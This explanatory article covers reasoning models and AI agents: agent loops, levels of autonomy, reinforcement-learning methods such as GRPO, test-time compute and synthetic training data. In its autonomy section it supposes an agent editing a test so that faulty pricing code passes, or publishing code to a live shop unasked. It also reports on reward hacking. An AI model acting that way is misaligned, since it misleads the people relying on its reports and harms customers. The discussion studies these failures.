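# Reasoning models and the autonomy of AI agents

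## What reasoning models, agents and autonomy are

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, often at great length, before it answers or acts. Developers use such models to run AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task for someone. Companies and researchers often call these agents "autonomous", which can mean that an agent can finish a task without help, that people let it act without asking them first, or that it does things nobody told it to do. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another.

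### From language model to reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words stored as numbers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, describes how software converts the user's text into tokens, the model produces new tokens one after another, and the software converts those back into text. For each new token, the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output.

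A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it answers immediately, it does little more work on a hard problem than on an easy one. Writing a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model produces while working on a problem, lets it do more computation before it answers, and each written step becomes input to the next.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives high up until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each line to fit that answer. A reasoning system goes through the lines and compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee bean, though its working is untidy (it has the candle "ground down" as it burns).

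Training compute is the computation a developer uses to make a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Test-time compute is the computation the finished model uses on a particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress came largely from bigger training runs for about a decade, but more of the recent gains have come from refinements after pre-training and from extra test-time compute.

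Users can ask an ordinary language model to work step by step, but a reasoning model is specifically trained to do so, usually by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because they offer verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Reasoning models cost more than ordinary ones, both to train and to use.

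Reasoning has also become a setting, so the same model can be used with or without it. OpenAI's developer guide for its GPT-5.6 models lists six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", for the same model. A user or researcher can separately set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write on one task. These settings affect cost, and they also let researchers test the effects of reasoning by varying its amount while keeping the model the same.

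Reasoning models can also produce training material for other models. Synthetic data are training examples, tasks or practice environments produced by models or programs rather than collected from people. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

### An agent is a model with tools in a loop

Definitions of "agent" have been a problem for decades. Willison (2025), a software developer who once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter, settles on a short one in the post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) This definition fits how engineers build these systems, but it doesn't specify how good the agent is or who supervises it.

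The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory, sets its permissions and runs the loop. In the coding agent that Bolin describes, the harness first builds a prompt from the user's request, a list of tools, and instructions on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again.

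Suppose a shop's software fails a test of an order for three items at 20 dollars each with a 10 per cent discount. A user asks an agent to fix the fault.

1. The model receives the request. Its chain of thought notes that the error message should come first, and it requests a run of the test. The harness runs it and returns the result: expected 54, got 59.90.
2. The model reasons about the number. Three items make 60, and 59.90 is 60 minus 0.10, so the program may be subtracting the discount rate itself when it should subtract that share of the price. The model requests the pricing file.
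3. The file supports the guess. The model requests a change to one line, and the harness makes the change, or first asks the user to approve it.
4. The model requests another run of the test, which passes. A last piece of reasoning concludes that the work is finished, and the model writes a message to the user. Since that message contains no tool request, the loop ends.

The model reasons between actions, when it interprets a result and chooses the next step. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, calls this "interleaved thinking". The harness and the test do everything else in the example. A model with its reasoning switched off could run the same loop, going straight from each result to the next request, and might do just as well on a fault this simple. The argument for using reasoning depends on longer tasks, where an early wrong guess can spoil many later steps.

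An agent's success is hard to credit to the model alone because so much happens outside the model. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) attribute every result to a combination of the model, the harness, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers gave the model better-suited commands for searching and editing files, as evidence that changing the interface can alter results when the model stays the same. A new agent may therefore outperform an old one because of better reasoning, better tools, or both.

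### Three senses of autonomy

The repaired discount shows all three senses at a small scale.

*Unaided capability* is how long or hard a task an agent can finish without help. In this example, it determines whether the agent finds and corrects the faulty line without a hint from the user. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate.

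*Granted latitude* is how far people let an agent act without approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's coding agent, Claude Code, requires the user to approve each action by default. The user can turn this requirement off, so the same model could make the same repair with a person checking every command or with no one present.

An agent takes *unrequested action* when it does something its instructions did not ask for or allow. The agent in the example might leave the pricing code as it was and edit the test to expect 59.90. The test would pass, but customers would still pay too much. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models finding loopholes in evaluations became more common during 2025. Unrequested action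 also includes overreach that has nothing to do with a score, such as publishing the repaired code to the live shop when the user had asked only for a fix.

In ordinary business use, an AI system may be allowed to do less than it can. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe two systems at ExxonMobil, their employer. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They judge it capable of pursuing an open-ended goal by itself, but a human supervisor must approve its consequential actions because a badly run repair job can corrupt other data further along. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

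The opposite case, a weak agent that nobody supervises, is just as easy to build. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background of a program, processing many sums without supervision. This is harmless with a calculator but would be less so with a company's passwords, and Zhu and Cai observe that people can give broad credentials to a weak model too.

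An agent's tendency to take unrequested actions also varies separately from its latitude. An agent that needs approval for every command can still propose an action outside its task, and a tired user can approve it without checking, while an agent with wide permissions may keep to its task. Latitude mostly affects how much harm an overstep does, because it determines whether anyone has a chance to stop it.

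### Five levels, set by the user's role

Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington give the most developed account of the latitude an agent is granted. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and they grade it on five levels by what the user still has to do. The user may be a person or another AI agent. Such scales are older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort companies' agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment and to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

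To show that an agent's level of autonomy can change while the technology does not, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools, computer and request fixed. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
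| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for preferences and expertise | Pauses the agent, comments, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets a login page or an action that needs consent | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log, uses an emergency off-switch |

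The step from level 3 to level 4 is smaller than it looks in a table. A level 3 agent asks the user what the finished report should be like, while a level 4 agent chooses a format itself and asks the user to approve it.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, contrasts this view with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy rises as capabilities progress. Zheng and colleagues take a middle position, setting a maximum level of autonomy for each level of capability and leaving the choice within that limit to a risk assessment. The limit is a rule of good practice that nothing in the software enforces, so a weak agent can still have broad credentials.

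Another objection is that the developer is not the only one who designs an agent's autonomy. Anthropic describes autonomy in use as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The developer picks the default settings, but the user may turn approvals off, and the model may stop to ask a question or carry on. If this is right, latitude depends partly on the model, because training that changes how often a model pauses for guidance also changes how much it does alone, even if the permissions stay the same.

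A level of autonomy describes a particular use of an agent better than it describes the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that one product could occupy several. An ordinary chat might be at level 1, while the same product's "deep research" mode ran at levels 3 to 5. Similarly, people using business platforms were closely involved while they set up an agent, but often not once an incoming email or a database change could start it.

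Feng and colleagues propose measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, it tries again with increasing help from a user, and its level depends on the least help it needs to reach that rate. The test does reflect design, since an agent built to wait for permission would stall in the first round. But it also gives a low level to any agent that fails alone, even one sold to run unsupervised. The result therefore depends partly on capability, which the definition of the levels excludes.

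The claim that reasoning makes agents more autonomous raises three questions. The first is whether a model that reasons at length finishes longer or harder tasks without help. Theory about how errors build up over many steps bears on this, as do experiments that vary reasoning in otherwise identical agents and measurements of how long a task agents can complete. The second is whether people give an agent more freedom when such a model runs it, and the best evidence is the record of what users permit. The third is whether the agent more often does things that nobody asked for. Evidence on this comes from deliberate tests and from incidents in which agents overstepped their instructions. Expert judgement bears on all three questions, particularly where direct measurements are scarce.

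## How models are trained to reason and how they spend test-time compute

In 2022 researchers found that an ordinary language model would write a chain of thought if the prompt contained a few worked examples, or just the words "Let's think step by step", and that this made it better at multi-step problems. Developers then trained models on step-by-step solutions, which helped further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, says the drawbacks of this training are that people have to write the solutions and that a model imitating them is unlikely to find a better method than theirs.

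OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives few details of the reinforcement learning but reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one isn't working. Accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used on each problem. Both of OpenAI's charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady improvement required repeatedly multiplying the compute.

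On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. It reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts. The rise from 74% to 93% came entirely from using more test-time compute on the same trained model. The rise from 12% to 74% is harder to interpret, because o1 was trained differently and also wrote much more per problem.

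### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DeepSeek published far more about its method than OpenAI did. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm its researchers had introduced in earlier work on mathematics.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, which differ because the choice of tokens is partly random.
2. A program scores every answer, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
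3. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each answer, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in answers with a negative advantage less so.

The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

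A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Other groups of eight come out like this:

| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
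|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore have a large effect. A group with no successes has no effect, which limits what the training can teach.

Two further terms in the update formula keep the model from changing too fast. One limits the credit for changing a token's probability in a single update, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. An older algorithm, PPO, calculates advantages using a second model, usually about as large as the first, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. That prediction is difficult when the first model may later discard what it has written. GRPO needs no such predictor, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO came close to GRPO's results only after careful tuning.

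Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If one bad step out of ten makes the answer wrong, training discourages all ten, and if a faulty chain of thought reaches the right answer by luck, training reinforces its mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the method can still favour sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound chain reaches the right answer, β the chance that a faulty one does, p the share of sound chains and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, a sound chain has an expected advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and a faulty one −p(α − β)/σ. As long as α is greater than β, training favours sound chains on average. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and 30% of chains are sound, the expected advantages are about +1.0 and −0.43. Both shrink towards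 zero as β approaches α, which happens when the model can guess the answer almost as easily as it can work it out.

GRPO also has known biases. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some researchers drop the division, although the model then learns less from a few successes among many failures. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related algorithm, cites work showing that GRPO can favour longer answers because of how it computes its updates. If answers grow longer during training, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to think things through.

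### What R1-Zero learned without worked solutions

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, directly from a pre-trained one. The training data consisted of thousands of problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions to imitate. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own markers, and rewarded correct answers and the right format. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers of up to 32,768 tokens, a limit that DeepSeek later doubled. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

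During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the token limit, so some of the extra length was probably useful, even if GRPO's bias also contributed to it.

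R1-Zero was trained on many examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its pre-training data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with several thousand readable examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero, but was much better at following instructions. DeepSeek also used R1's output to train smaller models.

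DeepSeek used fixed rules for scoring because models learn to exploit scores assigned by another model. Writing and general helpfulness have no such rules, so DeepSeek used a model to score them, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. It had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. Developers who want to train agents this way face the same difficulty, because it is easier to write a program that checks a sum than one that checks whether an agent handled a customer's complaint well.

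### Does the training add abilities?

R1-Zero's scores could mean that reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it made the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to determine which was true by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

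Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models (the same models before that training) on mathematics, programming and problems with images, across several families of models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. The base models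 also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained models' solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable and often narrows their range, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Wen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning sound, and a trained 32-billion-parameter model then beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But lucky guesses cannot explain the whole dispute. Yue and colleagues had read their base model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They also saw the same reversal in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

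A more damaging objection is that a fall in pass@k can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem with a true success rate of one in eight is already certain, for practical purposes, to fall within 256 attempts. Further training on it cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable along the way, although more went in the other direction. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (This requires a rule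 that penalises failures outright, because GRPO's advantages are all zero for such a group.)

During training, a model most easily loses the ability to solve problems that it solves only rarely. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts all fail about 85% of the time, so the problem usually contributes nothing to training while updates from other problems keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies these problems as the fragile ones and proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them.

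Whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities seems to depend on what the model already knows. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what small models knew by training them from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved single-attempt accuracy on that range but did not raise pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for the model to learn from.

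*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain calculations together, but only if earlier training had included some short chains. A model trained only on the separate calculations made no progress, although this conflicts with another group's result. By contrast, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. It suggests that the narrowing occurs when models have already been trained on solutions to the same questions. But Yue and colleagues also started from pre-trained models in their mathematics tests and still found narrowing, often at more than 32 attempts.

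Outside help can teach a model to solve problems it always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, then applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. On average, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied the missing ideas, the result is better evidence for combining teacher-written solutions with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

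Research from November 2026 is still divided on whether RLVR gives models new abilities. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find that training on hard problems extends what a model can solve, but that long training on them makes it forget easier ones (*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*). The forgetting can hide the gain in well-covered subjects such as mathematics, while on unfamiliar tasks the model has less to forget. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is more sceptical and reports that training changes a model's outputs but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

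The sceptics have shown that ordinary training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, but not that it must. Several of these experiments produced new abilities when the problems were hard but within reach. Most of this work also used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is a poor guide to the limits of the largest developers' training. Even if the sceptics are right, training still has a large benefit for unaided capability because models succeed more often on the first attempt. This matters for agents, since one that deletes a file or sends an email cannot try 256 times and keep the best result.

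### Serial and parallel spending

After training, a model can use extra compute serially or in parallel. In serial reasoning, later work builds on earlier work, as in a long chain of thought. Parallel attempts are separate, and a selection method chooses among them. In the Stanford lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown says that serial reasoning makes the user wait longer, while parallel attempts finish sooner but achieve less with the same compute.

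The simplest way to choose an answer from several attempts is by majority vote. If a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. If it is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree with one another, the same vote lowers accuracy to 35.2%. Adding votes only makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. According to Brown, voting took an earlier model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but the gains level off before 100 attempts.

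If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, fifty independent tries will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The extra tries are only useful if a person or program can pick out a success from about 47 failures. OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, shows how much the method of selection matters. A version of o1 with extra programming training wrote many candidate programs for each problem and could submit 50 of them. It scored 213 points when it chose them using the contest's sample tests, tests it had written and a learned score. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. When the model was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the contest's grader did the checking, and the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

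In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive reasoning models each write three programs for each of 100 programming problems. When each model read its own three programs and picked one, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct, whereas 419 would have been correct if each model had answered once. Much of the shortfall arose because the models sometimes failed to name a usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions. Choosing by running the programs on the sample tests gave 453 correct submissions, at lower cost.

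Serial revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a model initially gets a share p of problems right, and revision corrects a share r of the wrong answers but spoils a share d of the right ones, revision helps only when p is less than r/(r + d). For example, if revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it lowers accuracy for a model that initially gets more than 80% of problems right.

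The compute needed for a chain of thought also grows quickly with its length, because each new token draws on all the text before it. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), mostly at ByteDance, found that accuracy on programming problems during training rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. When answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took about four hours on 256 specialised chips. They switched to combining longer reasoning with parallel attempts, using 16 threads that each wrote a program, checked it and revised it for up to 16 rounds. The final choice was as accurate as if a perfect checker had picked from 16 ordinary attempts. Without such a checker, however, the method used 7.6 million tokens per problem, nearly five times the 1.6 million needed for 16 attempts of 100,000 tokens.

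### Setting effort and reasoning between tool calls

The effort settings of current models mainly let the user decide how much serial reasoning the model does. Researchers have published several ways to control the length of a chain of thought. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude one that needs no change to the model. The software either cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer, or blocks the model from stopping and inserts the word "Wait". Training can also encourage shorter reasoning. The ByteDance team gave correct answers full reward up to 60,000 tokens, then reduced the reward steadily to zero at 90,000, which improved accuracy for a given number of tokens. Models also adjust the length themselves to some extent. R1 wrote less on easy problems than on hard ones, though it still overthought some simple questions.

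R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, so it had to do all its reasoning before it answered. Newer agents can reason between tool calls, so they can use the extra compute to reason about new information that a longer chain of thought could not supply, such as the 59.90 in the discount example. Reasoning between tool calls also allows much longer runs. Brown says that o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes, while systems built around current models can run for days or weeks.

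Effort can vary within a single task. Yang and colleagues had models draft plans at low effort and carry them out at high effort on 160 tasks involving everyday apps. The models could compare plans in advance, but they could not run several full attempts and keep the best, because each action changed the apps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five inexpensive models, completed 48.7% of the tasks in an ordinary run and 51.2% when it first chose between two plans. When the harness made it stop and review its progress after every two turns, it completed only 34.4%. The other four completed fewer than 15% in ordinary runs and often failed to follow the planning procedure, so their results are weak evidence about the value of planning. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 92.5% in an ordinary run, at about ten cents a task compared with two or three for Flash.

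## How models generate training data for other models

When a model uses test-time compute to solve a problem for a user, the developer can keep the chain of thought behind the answer. If a checker confirms the answer, the developer can train the same model or another one on the worked solution, which nobody had to write by hand.

### The loop in STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear description of this method in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner). They started with an ordinary language model, thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions, and about ten worked examples.

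1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the wrong attempts.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers tell it the correct answer and ask for a chain of thought that leads there. They keep the ones that do and delete the hint, so each looks like an unaided solution.
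4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.
5. The improved model attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

The model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday situations, it scored 36.6% when it had only the worked examples to follow and 72.5% after the loop. Training the same model to answer without reasoning gave 60.0%. On grade-school mathematics, the loop raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%. The model solved so few of the mathematics problems that less than 30% contributed a training example, and the hints added almost no further examples.

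The loop is close to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but it discards wrong attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less probable. V-STaR, a later version, uses the wrong solutions to train a second model that evaluates answers. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), this improved accuracy by 4% to 17% on common programming and mathematics tests.

In STaR, as in GRPO, a lucky guess counts as a success. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40 of 100 five-choice questions and guesses on the other 60. It gets about 12 of the guesses right, so 12 of the 52 solutions kept for training (23%) contain worthless reasoning. Allowing more attempts per question raises that share. With ten attempts, a model that guesses has an 89% chance of being right at least once. If the developer keeps one correct attempt per question, more than half of the training set is lucky guesses.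 Zelikman and colleagues saw this happen when they sampled more varied answers to get more data. On arithmetic, the model's written working degenerated into nonsense and the model stopped improving.

### Distilling R1

DeepSeek ran a much larger version of the loop while making R1. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the unfinished model wrote several answers to each prompt in a large set, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where no fixed rule could check an answer, an older DeepSeek model compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and answering factual questions. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the final 804,745 examples.

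DeepSeek first used the set to train R1 itself, by fine-tuning the original pre-trained model on it. The resulting model scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 74.0% for the unfinished model that had written the reasoning examples. A student model can beat its teacher this way because it trains only on the teacher's successes. But the AIME results cover 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem, and the extra 200,000 examples may have helped too.

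DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same examples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without reasoning training | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
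| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models are the best comparison because they share a base model. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other learned by copying R1's solutions and performed far better. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that distillation can give a model abilities that reinforcement learning did not. The benefit can be uneven. The smallest model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse at science and programming.

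However, all the distilled models scored below R1. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Building practice tasks for agents

Besides questions and answers, agents need an environment to practise in, tools to use and a way to check the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on a model it released that December, describes over 1,800 environments and 85,000 task prompts for training agents. Most of the tasks used real tools, and models built both the task and its environment in only about 5% of cases.

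| Type of practice | Tasks | Environment | Source of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

The 4,417 general tasks account for all of the model-built environments, 1,827 in total. An agent made them as follows.

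1. DeepSeek gives the agent a category, such as planning a trip, and an isolated computer with a command line and a search tool. The agent collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions and puts them in a database.
2. The agent writes tools for using the data, such as a function that lists every hotel in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves the task and a program that checks solutions. The solving program has to get its data through the tools and cannot read the database directly. If its solution fails the check, the agent revises one of the two programs.
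4. The agent makes the task harder step by step, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.
5. DeepSeek keeps only the tasks that its model solves at least once in 100 attempts.

One finished task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser if the hotel is cheaper. An agent may have to try many combinations to find a plan that fits, but a program can check the plan with a few comparisons.

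The same agent writes the task, the solution and the checker, so it can repeat a misunderstanding in all three without causing a visible failure. The software tasks are more reliable because they start from bugs that people reported and fixed. DeepSeek accepted a task only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing tests.

To measure the effect of the general tasks alone, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an early version of V3.2 using only those tasks. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tests of tool use whose tools and environments were not in its training. An earlier model that had practised only programming and search did not improve on them. This is good evidence that practice with many invented tools carries over to unfamiliar ones.

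DeepSeek ran this experiment with reasoning switched off, to exclude the effect of long chains of thought. An agent can therefore get better at using tools through synthetic practice without reasoning more when it acts. When a new reasoning model is a better agent than the last one, some of the improvement may come from such practice.

### Longer practice and a 12-hour test

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, describes a system for making practice tasks that are meant to require sustained work. The system addresses a common fault in synthetic tasks, where the environment may already contain most of the solution. One agent builds a command-line task, and a separate agent attempts it with only the public instructions. A review of that attempt looks for work that the builder had made unnecessary.

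In one draft of a task, the second agent had to calibrate data from a radio telescope, but a supplied tool already included the numerical fitting routines, so the agent ran them and passed. The builder then removed the routines, and in the next attempt the agent had to write its own fitting method and revise it when the errors stayed high. Once a task works, the system can extend it with new requirements that depend on earlier results.

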